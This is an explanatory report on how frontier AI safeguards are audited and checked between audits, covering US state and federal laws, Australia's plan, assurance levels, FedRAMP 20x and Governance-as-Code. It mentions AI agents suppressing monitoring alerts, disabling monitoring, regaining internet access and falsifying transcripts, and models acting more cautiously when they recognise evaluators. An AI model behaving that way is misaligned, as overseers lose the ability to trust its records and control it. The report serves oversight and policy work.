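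Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The description of methods may be the most informative part for outsiders, because it should show whether the auditor sent test requests through every surface or only read policies and interviewed managers. In a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, the auditor would also have to take a position if the alleged deviation was material.

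The Act does not specify how deeply the auditor must test. It gives the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary", which includes unredacted documents but may not include permission to run tests on live systems. The auditor must also follow generally accepted auditing standards, which may partly settle how much testing is required. The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. Software that analyses millions of log entries would then have to run inside the developer's environment.

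A yearly audit can also miss temporary faults. If a filter fails in February and engineers restore it in May, it will pass a test in November. The auditor will find the failure only by examining records from those months, and the Act doesn't require the developer to keep them.

### Who may audit in California

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that regulate AI auditors. AB 1405 sets minimum rules for all of them. SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of "independent verification organizations", which must show the state that they have expertise in assessing AI risks. Neither law requires developers to commission an audit.

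According to Mondaq, AB 1405 applies to audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An audit of whether a filter promised in an SB 53 framework is running would probably qualify. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may do these audits. They may not evaluate their own earlier work or have interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They also may not assign to an audit anyone who had material responsibility for its subject at the audited company in the previous 12 months.

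Each report must give the scope and objectives, the results with supporting documents, and the remedies for any faults. It must also state whether the company followed its own internal safety standards, list the audit's limitations and include a signed statement on compliance. The auditor must keep the report and its supporting documents for at least ten years.

Under these rules, tests that a developer's own staff run every night would probably count as evidence for an audit rather than as the audit itself, because the staff are not independent. An outside firm that wrote the test software might have trouble later judging whether the software was adequate, since it would be reviewing its own work. The developer could avoid this by having one firm design the tests and another audit them.

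SB 813 gives companies a modest reason to volunteer for audits. If someone sues over harm from a model, an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to Mondaq, the exact meaning is unclear, but courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. The wording could also help the plaintiff, for example if an audit found that a filter was missing and the company didn't add it.

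Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26, signed on 18 September, brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year. The state must now publish the criteria for the higher tier by 1 May 2027. Mondaq gives two dates for opening the register of auditors, 1 May and 1 December 2027. The order also convened experts to advise on four further measures:

- placing verification organisations inside frontier AI companies;
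- having them verify frameworks, model reports and risk assessments;
- a "kill switch" for frontier models, verified by the government;
- wider incident reporting that covers loss of control.

The advice was due on 16 November. California published its recommendations two days later, and according to Varona's news report, they call for further legislation, including ongoing oversight of developers. Such oversight could go well beyond a yearly visit, but the recommendations aren't binding until legislators act on them. Virginia is at an earlier stage. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* explains that its legislature has ordered a study of how to license AI auditors, which could lead to a bill in early 2027.

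Registration can't remove the pressure on auditors who depend on the companies they audit. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California assembly member, says evaluators have told her they must be careful because they want companies to let them back in. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares this with the ratings agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop around for a good rating. She suggests that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common fund, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. Automated tests would reduce the problem a little, because an auditor has less room to soften a numerical result than a written opinion, but the auditor would still choose the tests.

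Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology raises a different objection, that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only because the law requires it. Automated checks are particularly prone to this, since a company can run an easy test every night and pass it all year. A legal requirement would therefore have to cover the quality of the tests as well as their frequency.

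### The federal bill and Australia's plan

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require the largest AI companies to submit their models to independent audits. On 15 September 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, endorsed the audit requirement. It was the first time the company had backed a federal mandate for third-party assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The bill has supporters in both parties. Ted Lieu, a Democrat who co-chairs the House AI caucus, called for a committee vote in September, but no vote is known to have followed.

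Federal audits could eventually replace the Illinois ones. A developer may meet its Illinois duties by following a federal law that the state has approved, but the state can approve only a law that requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to its own. SB 53 has no such condition, and its substitution rule mainly concerns incident reports.

Australia's government announced its plan on 10 November 2026, after accepting all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare incident. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, lists six duties for developers of the most advanced models:

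- keep security controls in place during development and after release;
- find serious risks and manage them;
- let independent evaluators test their models;
- tell the government quickly about significant incidents;
- make their safety and security frameworks public;
- revise their practices when standards change.

A new regulator would enforce these duties and impose penalties. The government expects to introduce legislation in early 2027, but in November there was no bill text, and the government had not decided what the penalties would be or which companies would qualify.

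The duty to maintain security controls could support frequent checks, because a company breaches it as soon as a control lapses. The duty on independent evaluation might not support them unless the legislation also requires the evaluator to test safeguards, since an evaluator can measure a model's abilities without checking whether its filters are running.

### Automated evidence between yearly audits

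The measures differ in how much use they could make of automated evidence:

| Measure | Position in December 2026 | Automated checks between audits |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | Permitted; results could help show that a statement was reasonable |
| RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No known requirement |
| SB 315 | Audits start in 2028 | Permitted; some published summaries must be machine-readable |
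| SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed; registration of auditors still to come | Permitted as evidence; independence rules limit who can audit |
| FRONTIER Act | Before Congress | Depends on the final text |
| Australia's plan | Legislation expected in early 2027 | Undecided |

Illinois comes closest to encouraging automated checks. Its Act requires large developers to publish the summaries in their model reports "in a machine-readable format to facilitate verification of model claims", so a program could collect and compare every developer's summaries. But the Act sets no common format, and the summaries cover risk assessments and need not list safeguards. A developer publishes new summaries only when it releases a new or substantially modified model, and its own framework describes how it decides what counts as a substantial modification. If an engineer relaxed a filter mid-year, the published file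 could stay the same.

SB 53's good-faith exception gives developers an indirect reason to test. A company has a strong argument that its claim was reasonable if it can show that every surface passed its test on the morning it published the claim. That argument is weaker if the company never checked, though no court has yet decided how much checking the law requires.

The same exception can discourage testing. A company learns from a failed test that its statement is false, and it can't claim good faith if it then repeats the statement. The record of the failure may also help the state prove its case. In California's suit against OpenAI, Bonta already cites the company's own October report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Neither SB 53 nor SB 315 has a safe harbour for a developer that finds a fault through its own checks, repairs it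 promptly and reports it. But both laws tie the size of the penalty to the severity of the violation, so a court could treat a gap of one night more leniently than one of eleven months.

California could make automated evidence more useful without passing a new law. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report co-written by researchers from GovAI and other organisations, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices that will shape how SB 53 works for years. If officials expect frameworks to name the surfaces and the minimum block rate, software can test both. The report also says California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing developers. It is more optimistic than Americans for Responsible Innovation about the state's power to verify companies' claims. The statute's text is closer to that group's view, since it lets the attorney general enforce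 penalties but does not provide for routine inspections.

In Illinois, an annual audit could use nightly test results to cover the whole year. The auditor would first check that the test software worked, for example by switching off a filter in a controlled test and checking that the software reported the failure. A complete series of results would then show when each safeguard was running and how long any failure lasted. The Act does not prevent this, but the only records it requires the developer to keep are the audit report and any information the developer has redacted from published documents. A company could therefore delete its nightly results before the auditor arrived.

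## The frontier AI auditing proposal: setting the interval by how fast things change

Illinois will require one audit a year, whether the auditor is examining a board committee that may not change for years or a filter setting that may change daily. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., January 2026) suggests setting each interval by how fast the thing under examination changes. Outside auditors with access to confidential material would review the slow-changing parts of a company once or twice a year. Major events would trigger separate reviews, and software would monitor settings that can change at any hour.

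### Three rhythms

The yearly or half-yearly review covers governance, safety culture, release procedures, incident response and general security. An auditor learns about these mostly from interviews and documents, and the findings rarely change within a month. The findings also help the auditor interpret other evidence. For example, if staff describe a habit of cutting corners before launches, the auditor has reason to check test results from the week of a launch more carefully.

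Training runs, releases, later rounds of training and incidents each trigger a separate review, because these are the moments when a developer takes on a risk or discovers one. The auditor checks whether the developer had the right controls in place and whether its decision was reasonable. For a release, this could mean confirming that the model's biology filter reached its required block rate and that the committee that approved the release had seen the result first. A yearly audit might not check this until customers had been using the model for ten months.

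API behaviour, configuration and patterns of use change too often for either kind of review to keep up with. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want software to monitor these things continuously, log changes and raise an alert when the system departs from the state the auditor approved.

The interval should also depend on how much a change could affect risk. The list of people with access to a model's weights may change only a few times a month, but nobody can undo a theft, so a daily check makes sense.

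A lead auditor then combines the results, because a correct finding about one part of a company can mislead people about the whole. For example, a developer might have an excellent filter on its API but poor protection for its weights.

### How an audit conclusion lapses

Under the proposal, an audit conclusion stays valid only while the conditions it depends on hold. The auditor lists those conditions, such as the model version and the safety settings, and states which changes count as material. After a material change, the conclusion is flagged or downgraded until someone has reviewed it. The conclusion can also expire on a fixed date. Information security has a similar rule that certified organisations must maintain their controls continuously and correct weaknesses when conditions change.

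Suppose an auditor reports on 1 March that a developer's biology filter scans all traffic on twelve surfaces and blocks at least 95 per cent of known attacks. In the auditor's test, the filter blocked 962 of 1,000 attacks. The report lists five conditions: the model version, the classifier version, a blocking threshold of 0.50, the list of surfaces, and the rules that route users to different models. The conclusions expire after six months.

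| Date | Event | Effect on the audit conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | An engineer raises the threshold to 0.60, so the filter blocks fewer requests | Software flags the conclusion about effectiveness within an hour |
| 10 March | The auditor repeats the test, and the filter blocks 918 attacks | The auditor withdraws that conclusion; the one about coverage stands |
| 12 March | The engineer restores the old threshold, and the filter blocks 960 | The auditor reinstates the conclusion and records a three-day gap |
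| 2 April | The developer opens a thirteenth surface | Software flags the conclusion about coverage until tests pass there |
| 1 September | Six months have passed | Both conclusions expire unless the auditor has renewed them |

Such a system can react only to conditions that someone thought to list. For example, if the developer gave the model memory that persists between chats, users might more easily spread a dangerous project across several conversations, but none of the five conditions would have changed.

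Deciding which changes are material is harder. Financial auditors have established thresholds for materiality, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on what should trigger a new review of an AI system, including how much its capabilities would have to change. AI systems also change more often than most regulated products, and their behaviour can shift gradually. The closest precedent they mention is the EU Code's criteria for "similarly safe" models.

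A strict rule could overwhelm the reviewers. If engineers change settings 30 times a day and software flags 1 per cent of the changes, reviewers must check about 110 changes a year. A loose rule lets gradual changes through, since an engineer could raise the threshold by 0.01 ten times without any single step looking important. Software can catch this by comparing each setting with its audited value instead of the previous day's.

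### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same conclusion on very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues therefore define four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much the auditor checked and how much the auditor took on trust:

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | One system, through its API, with filters on and off; a few internal documents | Most of what the company says | $300,000–$600,000 |
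| 2, moderate | Several systems over months; samples of logs; incident records; staff interviews | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Any system, decision or member of staff, over several years; continuous automated monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
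| 4, very high | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, tests of the hardware and unannounced inspections | That nobody has a completely new way to cheat or break well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

The cost estimates are very uncertain. The paper recommends level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. It counts METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first audits at level 1.

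The proposal's continuous monitoring and automatic downgrading of conclusions belong mostly to level 3. At level 2, auditors do only a little monitoring, mainly to confirm that the model they examined is the one in service. In January, Brundage and colleagues judged level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible, but they thought level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon.

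Auditors at these levels have to know that nothing important is missing, which is hard when one small change can switch off a safeguard and an employee can carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. Confidentiality is another obstacle, because the records auditors most need are often the ones that would do the most damage if they leaked. Audit findings also start to go out of date immediately, even if they are complete.

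The proposed solutions range from rewards for whistleblowers to accounting for all of a company's computing power, so that a hidden training run would show up as missing computing hours. Cryptographic zero-knowledge proofs let a company prove a statement about private data without revealing the data. With them, a developer could record a tamper-evident fingerprint of its system and later prove that the system still matched it. They need too much computation to be practical for frontier models. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried a related technique, in which secure hardware hides the model from the tester and the tests from the developer, but only on small systems outside production.

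### Software that reads the developer's own logs

A developer could start comparing a filter's threshold with its documented value now, without any of this technology. But software that reads logs under the developer's control is only as trustworthy as the developer. Running it every hour catches mistakes sooner but adds no protection against deception, because every check of a falsified log will give the wrong answer.

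Such software would probably fit level 2, where auditors can detect carelessness but assume that the company isn't trying to fool them. It would still be useful, because a misunderstanding, not deception, left the internet connection open in Anthropic's tests. However, AI systems may alter records too, not just the developer. Brundage and colleagues expected that auditors would eventually face AI systems that scheme to undermine an audit, and six months later agents falsified parts of some transcripts in the Hugging Face case.

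An auditor can rely less on the logs by sending test requests from ordinary customer accounts and recording the answers independently. The tests then have to look like normal use. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an August 2026 experiment in which Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The models answered somewhat more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average, but newer models' written reasoning no longer shows when they have recognised the user. An auditor with a recognisable account could therefore overestimate how often a model refuses dangerous requests.

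### Third-party compliance reviews

A less demanding option is for an outsider to carry out the adherence assessment without judging whether the framework is good enough. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes three versions of such a review. GovAI researchers led the paper, and Brundage is again a co-author.

| | Minimal | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
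|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and subject experts |
| Evidence | Organisation charts, board minutes and public documents | Also internal procedures and staff interviews | Also daily operations, logs and tests |
| Method | Grade the framework's commitments as written | Turn them into a short list of controls | Turn them into a full list of controls |
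| Publication | The fact that a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| Response to a breach | No delay to any work | Delay some work until a few key areas comply | Delay some work until key areas comply |
| Interval | None fixed | 12 months | 12 months |

Even the comprehensive version happens only once a year, so it could miss the three-day fault in the earlier example unless the reviewer read the logs. The minimal version would almost certainly miss it, because board minutes don't record filter settings.

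The lists of controls closely resemble a control register. In an example from Homewood and colleagues, the objective is that a model's safety case, the documented argument that the model is safe enough, stays accurate after release. They break this objective into five yes-or-no controls, including two named staff who monitor the safety case, a quarterly review of threats and a meeting after each release. A program could confirm that the meeting took place on time, but not that anyone there raised a difficult question.

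The main benefit is likely to be better compliance, since research in other fields has found that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit. Staff may also tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior managers. A credible result could also reassure competitors, which matters because some companies decide how much risk is acceptable based partly on what rivals have released.

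Companies pay fees for reviews and spend managers' and lawyers' time on them, and some of this burden is the same however small the company is. Reviews also give outsiders sensitive information. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. A reviewer can wrongly clear a company and falsely reassure its board. The paper draws its evidence from other industries, so the size of these benefits and drawbacks at an AI developer is still unknown.

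### Who pays, and who is qualified

Philanthropists and the AI companies themselves provide most of the money for outside assessments. Brundage and colleagues say that payment must never depend on an audit's result, but concede that this isn't enough, because an auditor may still hope for repeat business. They cite as a warning the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which audited Enron before the energy company collapsed. Enron paid it about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so the firm had a lot to lose by upsetting its client.

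Their safeguards include a ban on lead auditors holding shares in the company, public disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They also want auditors to avoid depending on any one client. Other professions often limit a single client to 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees, which would be hard to meet in frontier AI auditing. An auditor whose only clients were six frontier developers would get at least a sixth of its fees (about 17 per cent) from one of them.

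Insurers, regulators or large customers could pay instead, or an industry-wide levy could fund the audits. Insurers have a particularly good reason to want accurate results, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Brundage and colleagues do not choose among these options, since there is little evidence on how well any of them works. They call for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

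The shortage of people may be harder to fix than the payment model. In January the paper estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time evaluating the safety of frontier AI at specialised non-profits and government institutes. METR had between 21 and 50 staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team.

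Brundage and colleagues propose to train academics, accredit auditors and let large firms hire specialists as subcontractors. They would also create an official body to inspect the auditors, modelled on the US board that oversees financial auditors. This would help, but they note that the American board's inspectors keep finding auditors who tick boxes and risk missing larger problems. Automated checks would free scarce experts from routine comparisons, but experts would still have to design the tests and investigate the failures.

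### Evaluators inside the company and the OpenAI dismissals

In October 2026, Anthropic announced how it would carry out its promise to admit outside evaluators. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. If METR still has no more than 50 staff, those six make up at least 12 per cent of its staff, all at a single developer.

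The reviewers cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture (a model's internal design). Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit with less access, needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers.

Critics doubt that evaluators can stay independent on these terms. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with staff will find it harder to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Yet Chiodo also argues that auditors need access to people more than to documents. Such access is hard to provide without the closeness he worries about.

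That kind of access depends on staff feeling free to talk. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak says he was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR on that investigation.

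OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear rules on handling sensitive information and denies dismissing them for raising safety concerns. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that the company suspected them of leaking details of its models' internal designs to an outside safety researcher. Security staff examined their personal phones and saw that some of the three had set their messages to that person to disappear. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, but it has not publicly explained how.

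The researchers call the stated reasons a pretext. They say they never received a written explanation of what information they had allegedly mishandled. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni denies ever sharing the company's intellectual property. The three had been warning colleagues that new model designs could make AI systems harder to understand or control.

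The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Disappearing messages are consistent with a leak, but also with ordinary caution about privacy. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the case to cut ties with METR, but so far it hasn't. Later in October, OpenAI said it had run a pilot in which METR and Redwood Research researchers worked inside the company to assess its safety systems, although METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings.

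Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other staff may now be more careful about what they tell an auditor. Homewood and colleagues had identified such self-censorship as a major limitation of outside reviews. They recommend private interviews, protection for whistleblowers and clear instructions on what staff may share. Anthropic instructs employees to share information with METR except in listed categories such as model architecture. METR has asked all developers to allow private interviews with staff.

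Automated checks depend less on people's willingness to talk, but an engineer may still be the only person who knows that a surface is missing from the list.

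## Compliance rules run as software: FedRAMP 20x and pipelines for the EU AI Act

The US government already requires some technology suppliers to run the kind of frequent, automated checks that Brundage and colleagues propose for AI developers. FedRAMP is the federal programme that approves cloud services for government agencies. Under its older process, a supplier wrote a security plan that often ran to 800 pages or more, and an assessor reviewed the service once a year. In March 2025 FedRAMP launched a process called 20x, in which suppliers prove their security largely with evidence that software collects and other software can read. A consolidated set of rules followed in June 2026. These rules protect government data and don't cover what an AI model might help a user do, but several AI safeguards depend on the kinds of settings they cover.

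### Indicators, evidence and outdated documents

Under 20x, providers must address a set of key security indicators, which are short statements of the outcomes a secure service achieves. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) includes the following:

- each user or device can reach only the resources it needs;
- the provider logs and monitors changes to the service;
- machines have appropriate limits on incoming and outgoing network traffic;
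- the provider reviews settings for drift;
- the provider can automatically generate a current inventory of its systems from authoritative sources.

An automatic inventory would help find surfaces that nobody has listed, such as Anthropic's feedback platforms. An AI developer could build the inventory from records of every program that sends requests to a model, so a new platform would appear even if nobody remembered to add it.

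FedRAMP lets providers choose what to measure. In guidance also titled *Key Security Indicators*, it says it is "intentionally vague" about the activities it expects because they vary so much between services. A provider can therefore choose measurements that suit its system, but it can also choose ones that are easy to pass.

The results go into a document that replaces the long security plan. FedRAMP's *Security Decision Record* (2026) requires one version for people and one in JSON, a text format that programs can read. For each indicator, the provider summarises its measures, how often they run, and the evidence that they are in place and working. Some providers must also include daily figures for up to the past year. With these figures, an assessor can see a failure that the provider repaired months earlier. The Illinois audit law doesn't guarantee that an assessor could see this.

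FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) applies directly to implementation gaps because it counts an out-of-date statement about a control as a vulnerability, which the provider must find and fix like any other. If AI developers had the same rule, a model report that still described last month's classifier would count as a fault even if the new classifier worked better.

### How often the checks run

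FedRAMP grades services from Class A to Class D, with stricter rules for the higher classes. Its rules on vulnerabilities set the intervals, and its rules on certification (FedRAMP, 2026) set the number of automated methods.

| Requirement under 20x | Class A | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check that machines are in their intended state | Monthly (recommended) | Every 7 days | Every 3 days |
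| Check of anything that is not a machine, such as a staff procedure | No fixed interval | Every 3 months | Every 3 months |
| Automated methods for each indicator | Optional | At least one (recommended) | At least two |
| Past results in the record | Optional | Summaries for up to a year | Daily figures for up to a year |

FedRAMP is still developing the 20x rules for Class D, but they already call for at least four automated methods per indicator. Several methods guard against a faulty test. For example, one program could read a firewall's settings while another tries to get through the firewall. The 20x rules are specific, but they still conflict on past results for Class B, which the certification rules only recommend and the Security Decision Record rules require.

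The interval between checks could have mattered in the Hugging Face case, where agents regained internet access on 8 July. OpenAI's repair had passed its tests on 6 July. If software had compared outgoing traffic with the permitted destinations every three days from then, the next check would have run on 9 July, two days before the attack began. With a seven-day interval, it would have run on 13 July, the last day of the attack.

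The rules on vulnerabilities are mandatory from 7 December 2026, with a grace period until 7 March 2027, so there has been little time to see how providers cope with them.

### The outside assessor and what happens on failure

A Class C provider must also have an independent assessment at least once a year. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) divides the work into two parts. Verification confirms that the documented measures exist, and validation confirms that they have the intended effect. If a provider documents a firewall, the assessor checks first that the blocking rules exist and then that the firewall blocks traffic. The assessor must examine the technology itself, including the underlying code where appropriate, and may not review only documents or screenshots.

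For the second 20x pilot, FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment* required assessors to test whether a provider's automated checks were effective and complete, and whether they covered every resource on the provider's list. Screenshots and copies of settings did not count as evidence, except when the assessor was testing the process that produced them. Assessors also could not recommend whether FedRAMP should approve the service. That rule gives a provider less reason to press its assessor for a favourable verdict, although the provider may still press for mild findings.

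When a check fails, the provider treats the failure as a vulnerability, estimates how badly it could affect government agencies, and should reduce the risk within a set time. The failure does not automatically end the provider's approval. In Class C, the recommended time for a flaw that attackers could reach from the internet and probably exploit ranges from two days for the highest impact rating to 48 days for the lowest rating with a deadline. A breakdown in the checking process also counts as a vulnerability. This partly answers Gomez and colleagues' worry that audit software itself needs auditing, since a broken test has to go through the same repair process as a broken control.

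Providers that ignore the rules can lose their certification. For incident reporting failures, FedRAMP (2026) first asks for a corrective action plan and allows three months for repairs before it may revoke certification. It moved faster after a July 2026 test of whether providers answered urgent messages, when FedRAMP (2026) required those that had not responded to submit a plan by 4 August or lose their certification the next day. Losing certification matters to providers because the government is also their customer. A regulator would have to apply similar pressure to an AI developer that sells mainly to the public.

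### Pilot results and criticisms

According to AWS, Amazon's cloud business, participants in the second pilot had to automate validation of at least 70 per cent of the indicators. FedRAMP reports that the most successful participants put experienced engineering and product teams in charge of the work. It also discourages providers from using separate compliance teams to find vulnerabilities, unless those teams take their data directly from the people who run the service. Because this means engineers check their own work, the yearly outside assessment matters more.

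There are no known published figures on how many faults the pilots' checks found or missed, or on whether the services became more secure. The pilots therefore show that companies can run such a system, but not how well it prevents breaches.

Schellman, an assessment firm, says machine-readable documentation is the biggest bottleneck for most providers moving from the old process. AI developers would probably face the same difficulty, because their model reports are long prose documents. Lunato and Hughes, writing for the cloud vendor Knox Systems, object that the current rules still let a provider arbitrarily set the impact rating, which determines the deadline. For an exposed flaw in Class C, lowering the rating from 5 to 3 extends the recommended time from two days to 16. A requirement for AI developers could avoid this by setting deadlines in advance for specified failures, such as a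 filter missing from a surface.

### Which AI safeguards resemble cloud settings

Some AI mitigations could go into a system like 20x with few changes:

| AI mitigation | Closest cloud control | What software can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted access to model weights | User permissions | Current accounts and an approved list |
| Records of what staff and agents do | Tamper-resistant logging | Events that should be in the log and events that are |
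| Isolated test environment | Limits on network traffic | Permitted connections and those that succeed |
| Presence and settings of a misuse filter | Checks for configuration drift | Live settings and documented settings |
| Effectiveness of a misuse filter | Partly like testing a firewall | Results on a sample of attacks and a required block rate |
| Refusal training | None | A sample of the model's answers and the expected behaviour |

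Refusal behaviour is different because no setting records it. Training spreads the behaviour across the model's weights, so an engineer can't confirm by reading a file that the model declines dangerous biology requests. The model may also refuse a request once and answer it the next time. If it refuses 300 test requests in a row, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate on similar requests is below about 1 per cent. Over a million such requests, that could still mean nearly 10,000 dangerous answers. The estimate also depends on the choice of test requests, and it may be too optimistic because attackers look for wordings unlike those in the test.

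### How Governance-as-Code turns an article into a rule

*Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) applies software checks to the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. These duties are separate from the ones behind the EU's Code of Practice. Paul and Nandy wrote for a deadline of 2 August 2026, but according to National Law Review, the EU has since moved the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

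Their checks run in a deployment pipeline, the automatic series of steps through which engineers send new software before release. Article 9 of the Act, which requires continuous risk management, shows how a legal duty becomes one of these checks:

1. Paul and Nandy look for a way in which a generative AI system could break the duty without anyone noticing. A chatbot may look up its answers in a collection of documents. If staff rebuild the collection, the answers can get worse even though the model hasn't changed, and the company may not regard the rebuild as a "substantial modification" that requires a new legal assessment.
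2. They turn the problem into a yes-or-no question: is the document collection still the one that the company last assessed?
3. The software reads two hashes, one from the last assessment and one from the current collection. A hash is a short code computed from data, and it changes if the data changes.
4. If the hashes differ, the rule fails and the company must reassess the system, even though the model's weights are the same.
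5. The software saves the result in a machine-readable file, labelled with the relevant article.

The rules are written in Rego, a language for Open Policy Agent, a free program that tests whether a system meets written conditions. Of the framework's 43 criteria, the software checks 15 before deployment, covering data and risk management; 14 at release, covering attacks and outputs; and 14 on the live system, covering human oversight and logs. Depending on the criterion, it may read the source of the training data, test results, the random settings used for each answer, or records of human intervention.

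Many legal duties contain no number. Article 15, for example, requires "appropriate levels" of robustness. Paul and Nandy have the company declare a threshold for the share of attacks the system must withstand:

required pass rate = the higher of (minimum standard) and (rate claimed in the documents − permitted drop)

Suppose a company claims that its system withstands 95 per cent of test attacks, permits a drop of three percentage points, and works in a field where the minimum is 90 per cent. The system must reach 92 per cent, so a new version that scores 91 per cent fails the check even though it beats the minimum. The record includes all three inputs and their sources, so an assessor can challenge them.

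This formula would suit a biology filter well because it ties the test to what the developer has published. But a company could lower the required rate by claiming less. If the same company had claimed only 85 per cent, the required rate would fall to the 90 per cent minimum. The minimum therefore has to come from outside the company, and someone has to update it as attacks improve.

The software has to measure fairness more indirectly. It sends the same request many times, changing only a personal detail such as the user's apparent age or income, and compares eight features of the answers, including how cautious they are. The system passes if no feature shows a statistically significant difference between groups. But a company that sends fewer requests is less likely to detect a real difference, so the rule also needs a minimum sample size.

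A release can go ahead only if it meets the required criteria. The full set of pre-deployment checks adds about 45 minutes to the chatbot's pipeline, including 32 minutes of attack tests, and the company can hold the release until those tests finish. After release, the software monitors changes in the document collection, the instructions given to the model, add-on training, and the pattern of answers. It also tests for new abilities every month. Minor changes trigger automated attack tests within four hours, and more serious ones trigger a human risk review within 48 hours. A newly detected ability triggers a full reassessment.

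### The two deployments

Paul and Nandy tested the framework on two companies' systems and compared it with a manual audit by legal and engineering experts:

| | Advisory chatbot | Marketing text generator |
|---|---|---|
| Daily use | 12,000 queries | 3,500 items |
| Faults found by the manual audit | 8 | 4 |
| Of those, faults found by the software | 8 | 4 |
| Faults flagged in existing documents | 0 | 0 |
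| Hours for the manual audit | 72 | Not reported |
| Hours with the software | 18 | Not reported |

Of the 18 hours spent on the chatbot, people spent 14 reviewing failures that the software had flagged. The saving came mostly from collecting evidence automatically, and most of the remaining work was human judgement.

The chatbot's fact sheet was the clearest case of an outdated document. Staff rebuilt the chatbot's document collection weekly without reassessing the system. Over six weeks, the share of test questions that drew invented answers rose from 3.2 to 7.1 per cent, but the fact sheet stayed the same. The hash comparison flagged the first rebuild, before anyone needed to measure the rise in invented answers.

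Other tests found safeguards that existed but worked poorly. The chatbot had a filter against prohibited advice, but 8 per cent of 200 attacks still got such advice out of it. The marketing system's filter blocked 99.2 per cent of openly harmful text but let through 34 per cent of claims that were technically true but misleading. Both systems would have passed a check that only confirmed the filters were running.

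Several of the twelve faults were missing practices, such as having no bias tests. A missing practice may break the law, but it is an implementation gap only if a document claimed the practice existed. The study therefore gives less direct evidence about false safety documents than it would if all twelve faults were implementation gaps.

The number of reviews needed can depend on how a rule is worded. In one finding, staff reviewed 50 of the chatbot's 12,000 daily answers, and the software flagged this as far too few to detect "a 5% quality deviation" with 95 per cent confidence. At that confidence level, staff need 59 reviews to see at least one bad answer when 5 per cent are bad, but about 370 to estimate the share of bad answers to within five percentage points. A control register should state which of these is required.

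The comparison is also limited because it covers only two systems, and Paul and Nandy designed the framework they evaluated. Matching the manual audit doesn't show whether both methods missed the same faults, and the results include no count of false alarms. The framework leaves people to handle organisational duties and decide whether a system is high-risk. Paul and Nandy warn that a pass shows only that a system met the criteria someone encoded, at the thresholds someone chose. A release check can stop only software that goes through the pipeline. If a developer connects a model to a feedback platform by another route, the pipeline may never test it.

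### Tools that read only answers and documents

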